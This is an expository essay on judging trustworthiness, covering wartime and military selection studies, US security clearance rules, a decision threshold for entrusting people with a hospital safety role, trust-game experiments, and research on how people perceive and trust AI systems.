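Interviews and questionnaires collect people's answers, whereas in an assessment centre trained observers watch several candidates carry out a variety of tasks. A well-known early example was the wartime programme of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency that preceded the CIA. By late 1943 the OSS was recruiting people hurriedly and without any professional screening, which was causing problems for its training branch. *Assessment of Men* (1948), by the OSS Assessment Staff, describes the programme that followed.

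Candidates spent three days in groups of about 18 at Station S, a country estate outside Washington. The staff gave them an obstacle course, a construction task, problems involving a brook and a high wall, and what the staff called a "stress situation". The staff borrowed two ideas from the British Army's selection boards. They lived with the candidates during the test, and they had some groups solve a problem without an appointed leader to see who took charge.

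The OSS staff thought that ordinary tests were good at finding disqualifying defects, but that selectors also needed to watch people in realistic situations to tell adequate candidates from exceptional ones. They assessed 5,391 recruits at Station S and at a second station that spent only one day on each group. They later tried to check their judgements, which was unusual in wartime, by obtaining descriptions and ratings of 1,187 of the recruits from superiors and colleagues overseas.

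The staff therefore had overseas reports on only 22% of the people it had assessed, and little of the evidence survives. According to *Factors underlying the psychological and behavioral characteristics*, the only surviving dataset with all the final ratings covers 133 candidates from near the end of the programme.

### Asking fellow trainees

Candidates at Station S knew the staff was judging them. Fellow trainees see a person for weeks, often when she is tired and no superior is around, so they may notice that she does her share of the cleaning only when an instructor is watching. In 1947, Williams and Leavitt studied whether trainees' ratings of one another predicted combat performance, and later military research found that such ratings predict how well people lead.

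Armed forces now use peer ratings in important decisions, including which officers will command battalions and brigades. At one school for officer candidates, trainees rate how much they trust one another, and the results affect their final ranking. This may distort the ratings a little, because trainees who know the ratings count have a reason to mark down rivals or trade high ratings with friends. Another risk, for a job like the safety officer's, is that peers will give high ratings to loyal people, who seem less likely than others to confront wrongdoing.

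### Bomb disposal in Northern Ireland

In *Development of Courage in Military Personnel*, the psychologist Stanley Rachman (1982) studied British soldiers who had disposed of bombs in Northern Ireland, which let him compare selectors' opinions with conduct in real danger. Between 1969 and September 1981, the soldiers' corps dealt with 31,273 incidents and lost 17 operators. Before training for this work, soldiers took personality tests, and a psychiatrist interviewed them and graded their suitability.

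Rachman and his colleagues took a random sample of 52 operators who had served four-month tours between 1974 and 1977. Two experienced officers read senior officers' end-of-tour reports without knowing whom they described, and rated each operator above average, average or below average. The psychiatrists had seriously doubted the suitability of more than half of these operators. A few served even though the psychiatrists had judged them unsuitable.

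| Psychiatrist's grade before the tour | Operators | Above average | Average | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory, with minor or no reservations | 21 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Considerable doubt | 28 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Unsuitable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Operators whom the psychiatrists doubted did about as well as the others, and two of the three "unsuitable" ones earned above-average reports. The personality tests were little better at predicting performance. Only two of the 28 scales separated above-average operators from below-average ones, with the above-average operators being more tough-minded and more forthright. Chance alone could be expected to produce one or two such differences, though the difference in forthrightness was larger than chance would usually produce. Rachman suspected that senior officers simply liked these traits in a soldier.

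The results suggest that once an organisation has trained people well and removed the obviously unsuitable, a further interview adds little. They don't show that psychiatrists can't recognise people who are unfit for dangerous work. Operators had to be at least sergeants or captains, so the army had years to lose or hold back its least suitable soldiers, and fewer than 5% of operators did the job unsatisfactorily. "Below average" here therefore means below the average of a very competent group. The army may also have sent weaker operators to easier places, since fewer of them had started in Belfast. With only 52 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time.

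Exceptional operators were slightly easier to distinguish. Rachman compared 37 soldiers decorated for gallantry with other operators, using tests from before they earned their medals. The other operators reported few bodily complaints and worries about their health, and the decorated soldiers reported even fewer. In a later laboratory experiment, decorated and undecorated operators made difficult distinctions under threat of an electric shock. The two groups performed equally well and said they felt much the same, but the decorated operators had lower heart rates during the hardest parts.

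Popular accounts exaggerate this result. Rachman measured heart rates in a laboratory, with no risk of an explosion, and his main finding was a difference between two groups. The blog post *Why do life-threatening situations make some people more calm?* claims instead that the heart rates of the best bomb-disposal experts drop when they are in danger. A slow pulse would also be a poor requirement for the job, because nearly two-thirds of the operators in Rachman's fullest sample felt significant fear at some point in their tour, and almost all of them did the work well.

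Training seems to have mattered more than any trait that the tests measured. After a three-week course, novices were about 80% as confident as experienced operators. Paratroop trainees rated their ability to cope at 41% before their course and 80% after it, and all of them finished except one who hurt his ankle. Confidence was only weakly related to performance among the paratroopers. Still, a hospital might gain more by letting its safety officers practise stopping an operation than by adding another test to the application process.

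### How the US government grants a security clearance

Governments can't easily test whether someone will keep secrets for thirty years, so they investigate the person's past. In the United States, executive branch agencies follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) when deciding who may have access to classified information. The Director of National Intelligence issued the guidelines as Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of such rules.

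An adjudicator, the official who makes the decision, considers 13 subjects: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of information technology. For each, the guidelines explain why it matters and list facts that count against a person and facts that may outweigh them.

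Suppose an applicant has US$30,000 of debts that she can't pay. This counts against her because it may show poor self-control, and because people desperate for money may break the law to get it. It counts in her favour if the debts came from a medical emergency and she has acted responsibly and kept to a repayment plan. If she borrowed the money to gamble and hid her losses, both facts add to the concern.

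The adjudicator then considers nine factors: how serious the conduct was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, how old she was, whether she acted voluntarily, whether she has changed, her motive, whether anyone could use it to pressure her, and how likely it is to happen again. The guidelines give these factors no points or weights. Instead, the adjudicator must make a common-sense judgement of the whole person, based on favourable as well as unfavourable information. One subject can be enough for a refusal, and so can a pattern of smaller problems. The adjudicator must refuse if any doubt remains.

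Lying about the debts may do the applicant more harm than having them. Deliberately leaving them off the form is a separate ground for refusal, while correcting the form promptly, before anyone confronts her, counts in her favour. This is sensible, because many reliable people have money troubles at some time, and whether she discloses hers when asked is better evidence of her reliability than the debts themselves.

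According to the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. For example, if 95% of loyal applicants and 70% of disloyal ones have clean records, a clean record raises the odds that an applicant is loyal by a factor of only about 1.4.

The guidelines also focus on debts, secrets and relatives abroad that somebody could use to put pressure on an applicant, and contain little about judging how brave she is. Courage is hard to predict, so it is often more practical to ask what pressure a person is likely to face than how well she would resist it. For the same reason, the hospital can limit the pressure on its safety officer by giving surgeons no say in whether she is promoted.

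The guidelines for granting a clearance also govern whether someone keeps it, and the official *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists separate directives on what holders must report and on continuous evaluation. When something worrying emerges about a holder, the adjudicator considers whether the holder reported it herself, answered questions fully and truthfully, sought help, dealt with the problem and changed her behaviour. The agency may suspend her access in the meantime. It can then withdraw the clearance, or let her keep it with a warning or under conditions that limit the risk. If she loses it, she can seek a review, but the agency makes the final decision.

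### Limits that a better test may not remove

People try to look good whenever they know someone is judging them. Rachman thought most soldiers wanted to pass the personality tests and strongly tended to give flattering answers. If everyone exaggerated equally, this would do no harm, because the applicants' ranking would stay the same. But dishonest applicants probably exaggerate more, since they have more to hide and fewer scruples about hiding it. Longer observation and facts that other people can confirm both help, though a patient impostor may deceive even the people he lives with.

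Selectors also rarely find out what happens to the people they reject. Between April 1974 and December 1977, the army's psychiatrists rejected only 25 of several hundred non-commissioned soldiers for bomb disposal, and those 25 had almost the same test scores as the soldiers they accepted. The army later accepted seven of the 25. It could have found out whether the psychiatrists were right by sending all 25 to Northern Ireland, but few organisations would take that risk with live bombs. Decisions to refuse security clearance are even harder to check, because people without access to secrets have no opportunity to betray them.

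A staged test can't reproduce everything a candidate would face in the job. A hospital might hire an actor to play a furious surgeon and see whether applicants stopped him. This would show whether they knew the procedure and could speak up while someone shouted at them. But the applicants would know that the actor couldn't damage their careers and that the hospital wanted them to stop him.

Similarly, Rachman's operators treated every call as genuine until they knew otherwise, yet dealing with false alarms and hoaxes did not make them more confident. Their confidence rose almost to the level of experienced operators once they had made their first real bomb safe.

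## From an estimate of trustworthiness to a decision to entrust

A hospital can use interviews, tests and references to estimate how likely an officer is to do her job. Whether that estimate is high enough to entrust her with the job depends on how much the hospital gains if she does it and loses if she doesn't.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the trustee honours the trust. Let *G* be what the truster gains if the trustee honours it, and *L* what the truster loses if she doesn't, both compared with not entrusting her at all. On average, entrusting is worth

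*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is more than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the US$5 trust game, the first player can gain or lose US$5, so the formula gives the same break-even chance as before, 50%. The truster needs to be 67% sure if the loss would be twice the gain, and 90% sure if it would be nine times the gain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, give an equivalent ratio and credit it to earlier experiments by Snijders and Keren.

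Deciding whether to entrust someone requires a comparison with what would happen otherwise, which is easy to misjudge. If the hospital would otherwise leave the post empty, an officer who fails to stop a wrong operation hasn't caused it, since the surgeon would have gone ahead anyway. She does harm mainly because the rest of the team checks less carefully when they think she is checking. If the hospital could appoint another applicant instead, it also loses whatever that applicant would have achieved. So an officer may be worth appointing when nobody else applies, but not when someone better does.

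### One officer and two posts

Suppose the hospital is considering an officer for two posts. A case is any occasion on which she ought to stop an operation. The hospital estimates a 0.95 chance that she can handle a case and a 0.9 chance that she means well, and assumes that she will fail if either quality is missing. If a surgeon puts pressure on her, it estimates a 0.3 chance that she will still stop the operation, which is slightly higher than the rate among the Amsterdam students.

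The first post is in a day clinic, where surgeons put pressure on her in 20% of cases. The chance that she honours the trust is

0.95 × 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.74.

The second is in the emergency theatre at night, where surgeons put pressure on her in 80% of cases. There the chance is

0.95 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.38.

If *L* is twice *G* in both posts, the threshold is 67%, so the hospital should give her the first post but not the second, even though her qualities are the same in both. At this threshold, the hospital should not appoint her to a post where surgeons put pressure on her in more than about 31% of cases.

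These figures treat ability, goodwill and courage as independent, but an officer who is sure of her facts may find it easier to contradict a surgeon. Surgeons may also push harder once they learn that she gives way, which could change the 20% figure. The formula assumes that the hospital cares only about average results, but a hospital that couldn't survive one large lawsuit should demand better odds.

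The most serious omission from this calculation is that some failures do more harm than others. It would qualify the officer for the day clinic even if she gave way to every surgeon who objected, because she would still handle 68% of cases properly. That makes sense only if failing under pressure does no more harm than failing at any other time. It may well do more, since nobody else is likely to correct a mistake that a senior surgeon is defending. If *G* stays the same but the harm from a failure under pressure is more than about 3.4 times *G*, instead of twice *G*, the officer is not worth appointing to the day clinic either.

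In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter describes several ways of trusting badly, most of which amount to getting one of these quantities wrong. A naive or cynical person has the wrong *p*, and someone who doesn't appreciate what she is risking has the wrong *L*. People may also overlook how much the trustee would gain by betraying them. That gain is not in the formula, but it should lower their estimate of *p*.

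Carter also distinguishes trusting well from being lucky. In his example, Inspector Pazzi is after an art thief and relies on help from a museum curator who has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be the curator's lover, and the curator tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. Pazzi chose sensibly, but he succeeded only because the coin landed in his favour. Similarly, a hospital that put its officer in the emergency theatre might see her stop the first wrong operation and conclude that it had judged her correctly, even though the risk had not been worth taking.

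### The cost of being betrayed

People often depart from this rule. One proposed reason, which economists call betrayal aversion, is that being betrayed hurts apart from any money lost, so people demand better odds to trust a person than to enter a lottery.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested it with 145 students in the Boston area. In their trust game, the first player could take US$10 for certain or let a partner choose either US$15 each or US$22 for himself and US$8 for her. Compared with the certain US$10, she could gain US$5 or lose US$2, so she would break even on average if the chance of her partner choosing the equal split were about 29%.

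They asked her for the lowest chance of having an honest partner at which she would take the risk, rather than for a yes or no. If the share of honest partners in the session was at least that high, her own partner's choice decided what she received. Otherwise, she got US$10. She had no reason to exaggerate, because naming a higher figure couldn't make her partner more honest and might rule out a risk she wanted to take.

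Other students answered the same question about a lottery. One version set payoffs for two people, identical to those in the trust game, and another involved no second person. On average, students required a 54% chance in the trust game, 32% in the lottery for two and 37% in the lottery for one. According to the formula, the 54% threshold means that students in the trust game acted as though being cheated out of US$2 were a loss of about US$5.90. The 32% threshold implies a loss of about US$2.40.

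*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to earlier ones in the United States, for a total of 833 participants. On average, people required a chance of a good outcome 15 percentage points higher when a partner decided the result than when a lottery decided it for both of them. The difference had the same direction in all six countries, but was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. Bohnet and colleagues infer that a political leader would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate.

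Another experiment separated the pain of learning about a betrayal from the risk of being betrayed. *What you don't know won't hurt you* reports that people invested about a third less when they might learn that their partner had betrayed them, although the chance of betrayal was the same. The drop in investment is hard to explain if people care only about the money.

Other researchers have failed to find betrayal aversion. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) asked 841 people to choose whether to risk money in trust games or in lotteries that also paid a second person, and made sure that people thought the odds were about the same in both. People were more willing to risk money on a partner than on a lottery.

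Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that the original method also picks up attitudes to unknown odds. The students didn't know the odds in any of the games, and people may treat unknown odds differently when they depend on what other people do, even if nobody can betray them. When Li and colleagues measured these attitudes separately, betrayal aversion disappeared. They found instead that people were unusually insensitive to differences in how likely others were to be trustworthy. Such people prefer a lottery when the odds are good and a person when the odds are bad.

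How researchers ask the question may explain part of the conflict. A student who names a minimum percentage is setting a general condition, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser did not tell the partners that students were doing this. Someone who must accept or refuse a particular partner may feel that she is judging him. If so, the pain of betrayal and the awkwardness of refusing could both be real, and the awkwardness could matter more in face-to-face decisions such as appointments.

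Even if betrayal aversion is real, a hospital probably should not act on it. A patient who loses the wrong leg is harmed just as much whether the cause was a faulty computer or a cowardly officer. A manager who would take an officer's failure personally may therefore ask for better odds before trusting the officer than the patients' interests justify. The feeling may do some good in other settings, since *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* reports that groups with betrayal-averse members return favours more and trade more profitably.

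### Trust as a form of respect

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's players trusted their partners much more often than their own expectations and dislike of risk justified. Dunning and colleagues think people do this because they feel obliged not to question a partner's character.

Researchers compared a trust game with a second game that had the same payoffs. In both, a student could take US$5 for certain or take a risk on a partner. If the partner behaved well, each got US$10. If he behaved badly, he got US$15 and the student got nothing. In the trust game, the partner responded to the student's decision, while in the second game the two chose at the same time, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

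| | Study 1 (121 students) | Study 2 (97 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to trust in the trust game | 63% | 56% |
| Chose to cooperate in the second game | 31% | 36% |
| Average expected chance of a good partner, trust game | 44% | 49% |
| Average expected chance of a good partner, second game | 39% | 34% |

In either game, a player needed a 50% chance that her partner would cooperate to break even, so the average student was too pessimistic to justify the risk in both. The students were slightly more optimistic about the trust game, but not enough to explain why they behaved differently in it. When the researchers told them afterwards that the two games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. The low rate of cooperation in the second game is more surprising because it was not quite a true prisoner's dilemma. A student who expected her partner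 to cooperate would have earned more by cooperating too.

In a further experiment, some partners had to toss a coin to decide whether to return the money, so their character could not affect the outcome. Of the players, 44% trusted these partners, compared with 67% when partners chose freely, although the coin gave slightly better odds. Players also thought it less rude to keep their US$5 when a coin would decide. This is close to the opposite of betrayal aversion, because players were more willing to take a risk on a person's choice than on a coin toss.

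Players seem to find withholding trust unpleasant. The more tense and guilty they expected to feel about keeping the money, compared with handing it over, the more likely they were to hand it over. This difference explained 13% of the variation in their decisions, while their estimate of the chance of getting the money back explained 9% and their tolerance of risk explained 0.3%. Of those who handed the money over, 41% said they didn't want to or were unsure whether they wanted to, but only 18% said they shouldn't or were unsure whether they should. Players trusted just as often when their decision was completely private, so they weren't simply trying to impress anyone.

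Similarly, the philosophers J. L. Austin and Elizabeth Anscombe both held that you can insult someone by refusing to believe what they tell you, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

This politeness did little harm in the laboratory, where most partners turned out to be honest, but it is more dangerous in a hospital. A manager may give the emergency theatre to a long-serving nurse because turning her down would feel like calling her a coward, despite privately thinking she would give way to senior colleagues. The hospital can make refusal less insulting by telling every applicant in advance what the post requires, such as a confirmed occasion on which they contradicted a senior colleague. Deciding in a committee may also help, since Dunning and colleagues note that people trust less after discussing the decision in a group. But they add that this cost groups money in the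 trust game, so a committee could also become too cautious.

### Changing the odds

An organisation can change the odds. The hospital estimates that the officer would honour the trust in 38% of cases in the emergency theatre, but it needs 67%. The table shows how various changes would affect her prospects there.

| Change | Chance that she honours the trust | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 67% |
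| Training makes her ability certain | 40% | 67% |
| Her ability and goodwill are both certain | 44% | 67% |
| A backup check halves the loss | 38% | 50% |
| Pressure arises in 30% of cases instead of 80% | 68% | 67% |
| Her chance of acting under pressure rises from 0.3 to 0.75 | 68% | 67% |

Better training in the checks would hardly help, because she can already do them well. Reducing the loss would help more, but it would have to fall from twice the gain to about 0.6 times the gain before she qualified. The most effective measures are to reduce the pressure on her or to make her better at withstanding it, and reducing the pressure is probably easier. The hospital could keep surgeons out of decisions about her promotion and rule that an operation cannot start until she has signed a form. A surgeon who wanted to go ahead without her signature would then have to break a rule, and she would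 no longer have to interrupt him.

Sanctions can also change the odds. Suppose that an accountant could steal US$1,000, and that being caught would cost him his job, worth US$20,000 to him. If his employer checks one transaction in 20 and the checks are reliable, stealing costs him US$50 on average:

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −50.

A selfish accountant would then leave the money alone. On Baier's account, the employer would be relying on his fear rather than trusting him, but the money would be just as safe. Sanctions suit the night officer less well, because nobody may find out that she noticed a mistake and said nothing. If the hospital also punishes false alarms, she has another reason to keep quiet.

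Such measures seem to encourage trust more in some countries than in others. In *The Elasticity of Trust*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found that people's willingness to trust responded more to the likelihood and cost of betrayal in the United States and Switzerland than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. If people do dislike betrayal itself, preventing it will reassure them more than compensating them for it.

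### Widening discretion by steps

An organisation that is unsure of someone can give her a smaller responsibility first and see what she does with it. This works only if the smaller responsibility tests the quality in doubt.

The hospital's estimate of 0.3 might, for instance, reflect uncertainty about what kind of officer she is. Suppose a quarter of officers stand up to surgeons 90% of the time and the rest do so 10% of the time, which averages 30%. If the hospital starts her in the day clinic and she stops a surgeon who objects, Bayes' rule raises the chance that she is one of the braver officers from 25% to 75%, and the chance that she will act next time from 30% to 70%. That would bring her to 65% in the emergency theatre, just short of the threshold. If she does it a second time, she reaches about 77%, and the hospital should promote her.

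The hospital would learn almost nothing about her courage from a year of quiet nights. On average, only two in ten cases would put her under pressure and so test it. A hospital that promotes officers by length of service may therefore be promoting people whose courage it has never tested.

The threshold formula undervalues trying someone out because it counts only the results of the present decision. A post that loses a little on average may still be worth giving someone if it shows whether she can handle a larger one. But people with bad intentions can behave well during a trial. A dishonest accountant has good reason to handle US$100 perfectly for a year if he expects his employer to give him control of US$100,000 afterwards. Conduct in a small post is better evidence of conduct in a larger one if the temptation does not grow much between the two.

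### Whether monitoring displaces trust

Stepwise delegation requires someone to watch what the trustee does, and some philosophers think that watching destroys trust. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Partha Dasgupta's view that trust matters before one can monitor what others do. If the hospital sees everything the officer does and can correct it in time, it no longer needs to trust her with anything.

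Whether the hospital trusts the officer or supervises her may be more than a question of wording for patients, because monitoring may change how she behaves. Faulkner argues that people have a reason to be reliable when they can see that someone depends on them and expects them to be reliable. An officer who finds a camera pointed at her may conclude that the hospital expects her to be unreliable, and may then do only the work that the camera records.

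The reply is that without monitoring, the hospital has little to base its trust on. It would have to keep relying on its first impression of her, which might be too favourable or too harsh. Monitoring could also help her, since it might show her correcting mistakes that nobody else would have noticed.

The strength of this reply depends on what the monitoring can reveal. If an officer knows that a manager is watching, she will probably do the checks whether or not she cares about them. Suppose that 95% of well-meaning officers and 90% of ill-meaning ones do every check while a manager watches. Seeing an officer do them all should raise the hospital's estimate that she means well only from 60% to about 61%. Now suppose the manager instead reads the records of a night when the officer did not expect anyone to look, and that on such nights 95% of well-meaning officers still do every check but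 only half of ill-meaning ones do. A complete record then raises the estimate from 60% to 74%.

Unexpected checks are therefore more informative than constant ones, but secret surveillance would also offend her most if she discovered it. A reasonable compromise is to tell all officers that a manager will read the records of a few nights chosen at random. This doesn't single anyone out and leaves each officer unwatched most of the time. The hospital can then read fewer of her records as the evidence in her favour accumulates. This kind of monitoring gives the hospital a reason to trust her, whereas if a second officer followed her every night for ten years, the hospital would only be relying on the second officer instead of trusting her.

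### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

Parents who leave an unreliable teenager in charge of the house, an example of therapeutic trust, seem to ignore the threshold. If trust requires believing that the trustee will do what they are trusted to do, therapeutic trust isn't trust at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Frost-Arnold answers that trusting can mean accepting something without believing it. The parents plan their weekend as though the teenager will look after the house, which can be rational because it serves their aim of building a relationship of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the teenager then holds a wild party, the parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed, since they half expected it.

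The threshold formula can accommodate this with one more term. Let *V* be the value of the improvement that the truster expects from the act of entrusting. The threshold then falls to

(*L* − *V*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a weekend away is worth US$200 to the parents and a party would cost them US$600. If they ignored the effect on the teenager, they would need to be at least 75% sure of a quiet weekend before going. If they think the chance is 60%, going away costs them US$120 on average. They should still go if making the teenager more responsible is worth more than US$120 to them.

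Whether trust improves people is less certain. Faulkner's argument suggests that it can, because it gives the trustee a new reason to behave well. Peter Graham objects to a related part of Faulkner's theory, arguing that people who have internalised a norm of honesty were never indifferent to the truth. If Graham is right, trust may bring out an existing conscience but do little for someone without one. This fits Levine and colleagues' finding that guilt-prone people gave back a larger share when a partner had risked everything on them, while other people were less affected.

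Therapeutic trust is also easier to justify when the truster bears the loss. The parents risk their own carpets to help their child. A hospital that put a timid nurse in charge of the emergency theatre to build her confidence would be risking harm to patients, who are unconscious and have not agreed to it. It could build her confidence in much the same way by letting her run the checks in practice operations, or by giving her a budget to manage over the objections of a senior surgeon, where at worst she would waste the hospital's money.

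## How people judge the intentions and reliability of AI systems

The hospital might give part of the safety officer's job to an AI system that compares the consent form with a photograph of the mark on the patient's leg and alerts the team to stop if they don't match. Nurses and surgeons would soon form opinions of it, much as they do of a new colleague. People speak of trusting such systems, and psychologists have studied what they mean by trust, although some philosophers think the word is a mistake here.

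### Perceived trustworthiness, trust and use

A nurse who says she trusts an AI system may mean that it seems accurate, that she is willing to depend on it, or that she no longer checks a patient's leg herself. Drawing on Mayer and colleagues' model, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) calls these perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Trusting behaviour also includes changing one's mind because of a system's advice.

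Questionnaires often obscure these differences by asking in one list whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable. Everett and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate, since confidence that a system works well is itself a kind of trust. But a nurse may think a system is accurate and still be unwilling to rely on it because she rarely relies on anyone. In England, people's readiness to trust other people correlated with their readiness to trust automated technology at about 0.45.

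Engineers can't ensure that people will trust a system, even if they make it safer. Many hope that people will trust a system more if it explains its decisions, but the evidence on this is mixed.

A single figure for "trust in AI" also means little, just as saying that one trusts a colleague means little without saying what for. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI that generates text and images or helps manage staff. A review of more than 500 studies found that average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that some such differences may arise because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

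### Performance trust and moral trust

Performance trust is confidence that a system works well, and moral trust is confidence that it is honest and means no harm. Everett and colleagues take the distinction from Malle and Ullman, whose questionnaire measures performance trust through reliability and capability, and moral trust through sincerity and ethicality. People can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, autonomous weapons might be more efficient in battle than soldiers, but people strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they consider them less moral.

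Whether performance or morality matters more for trust depends on the system. In a preprint on 20 AI systems, Claessens and Everett found that performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as killer drones. A separate meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered, but was relatively more important for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. This makes sense because a map fails mainly by giving wrong information, whereas a chatbot can also flatter or mislead.

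People also seem to treat a machine's mistakes differently from a person's. When judging someone's ability, they give good performances more weight than bad ones, but they quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. For example, they may assume that a nurse misread a form because of tiredness, but expect a program that made the same mistake to repeat it.

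Some people may prefer a system with few scruples. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat in a die-rolling task if they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. People are also less likely to call an AI system's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. Similarly, the participants who played a prosecutor wanted a merciless juror. When someone says she trusts an AI system, she may therefore mean only that she expects it to favor her.

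### Seeing intentions in a machine

People can place moral trust in a system only if they treat it as capable of honesty or ill intent, whether or not it is. In experiments from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and others found that people applied social rules to computers and perceived personalities in them. The effect may depend partly on novelty. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, cite a recent replication with ordinary desktop computers that found narrower evidence for the effect. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* cites evidence that people form impressions of newer systems' warmth and competence, as they do with other people.

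Everett and colleagues also report a preprint, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion* (Landes, Claessens and Everett, 2026), in which participants said that "I trust the AI" made sense and was natural to say, unlike "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Everett and colleagues conclude that people think an AI system can have good intentions. The wording alone is weak evidence for that, because nobody asks the moon or the number five to do anything. A climber might find it just as natural to say "I trust this rope" without crediting the rope with good intentions.

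The mental capacities people attribute to AI systems depend partly on how others describe those systems. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched a short video about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those whose video presented the models as companions judged them to have more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than other participants did. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools affected people's attitudes but not their beliefs about mental capacities. A company can therefore make its chatbot seem to have more of a mind just by presenting it as a companion.

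### Intelligence, personlike qualities and benevolence

Mao and colleagues studied whether people trust an AI assistant differently depending on how intelligent and humanlike it seems. In July 2026, they had 270 American users of the discussion site Reddit read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. The researchers randomly varied whether the panel only summarised the post or also labelled its topics and checked its facts, and whether it included a short explanation of its output. Participants then rated the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence.

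| | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.81 | 4.14 |
| Association with perceived intelligence | 0.651 | 0.493 | 0.364 |
| Association with personlike qualities | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.335 |

Participants thought the assistant was competent but were close to neutral about whether it had their interests in mind. They mostly disagreed that it was like a person, rating it 2.61 out of 7 on average.

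Each association is the average difference in a trust rating, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation in one impression but not in the other. Perceived intelligence was positively associated with all three kinds of trust, most strongly with trust in ability. Seeing the assistant as personlike was positively associated with trust in its benevolence, but the associations with trust in ability and integrity were not statistically different from zero. This is plausible, because an assistant has to seem capable of caring before it can seem to care about the user.

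The order of the figures for intelligence partly reflects the method. People who thought the assistant intelligent also tended to find it personlike (0.393). If the analysis had not held this constant, the association between intelligence and benevolence would have been about 0.50:

0.364 + 0.393 × 0.335 ≈ 0.50.

The same calculation gives 0.52 for integrity and 0.66 for ability. So people who thought the assistant clever also tended to think it well-meaning, almost as much as they tended to think it principled.

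None of this shows that making an assistant more personlike would make users think it more benevolent. Participants gave all these ratings in the same survey, so people may instead find an assistant more personlike because it seems to care about them. A general fondness for AI could also produce both impressions. If that fondness correlated at 0.6 with each impression, the two impressions would correlate at 0.36 even if neither affected the other. The questions about intelligence and ability also overlap, since participants rate whether the assistant is competent on one scale and whether it has the expertise to analyse the post on the other.

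The randomised part of the experiment leaves it unclear whether believing that an assistant can do more makes people think it more intelligent. Showing three functions instead of one made participants think that the assistant could do more (0.402), and those who thought it could do more also thought it more intelligent (0.595). If the first belief simply caused the second, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.24 (0.402 × 0.595). The actual rise was 0.128, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested, but the experiment was too small to rule out a rise of 0.24. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably changed any of the three kinds of trust, so a designer can't count on either to gain users' trust.

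### A trustee with no use for money

Participants risk no money when they give ratings, so some researchers have instead used trust games with an AI system as the second player. Everett and colleagues point out that this is a problem because AI systems are unlikely to value money as humans do.

In the US$5 game, a human partner who returns US$10 could have kept it, whereas a program has no evident use for the money. The program's choice to return it may reveal how its developers built it, but not whether it would resist a temptation. A player who hands the program US$5 may only be confident that it follows a rule for sharing, as she might be that a vending machine will give change.

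A player's decision to hand over money is harder to interpret when the partner is a program. Some people give money to a human partner because they want the partner to have it or, as Dunning and colleagues argue, because keeping it would feel insulting. If players gave less to a program than to a person, they might trust it less, or they might not mind being rude to it. They might also give more to a program, if being cheated by it hurts less than being betrayed by a person.

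An experimenter could pay the program's winnings to its developer, but players would then partly be deciding whether to trust the developer. It may be more useful to see whether people depend on a system for something it can do, such as giving advice or carrying out a task.

### Advice that people distrust and follow

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who said they trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. They were especially wary of an AI system that gave utilitarian advice, which is advice to do whatever has the best overall results even if it breaks a moral rule.

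People can be influenced by an AI system's moral advice even when they trust human advisers more. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants received advice on everyday moral dilemmas. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but a large language model's advice changed their judgements just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more, but tended to move their judgements towards the AI system's advice, especially when it followed moral rules.

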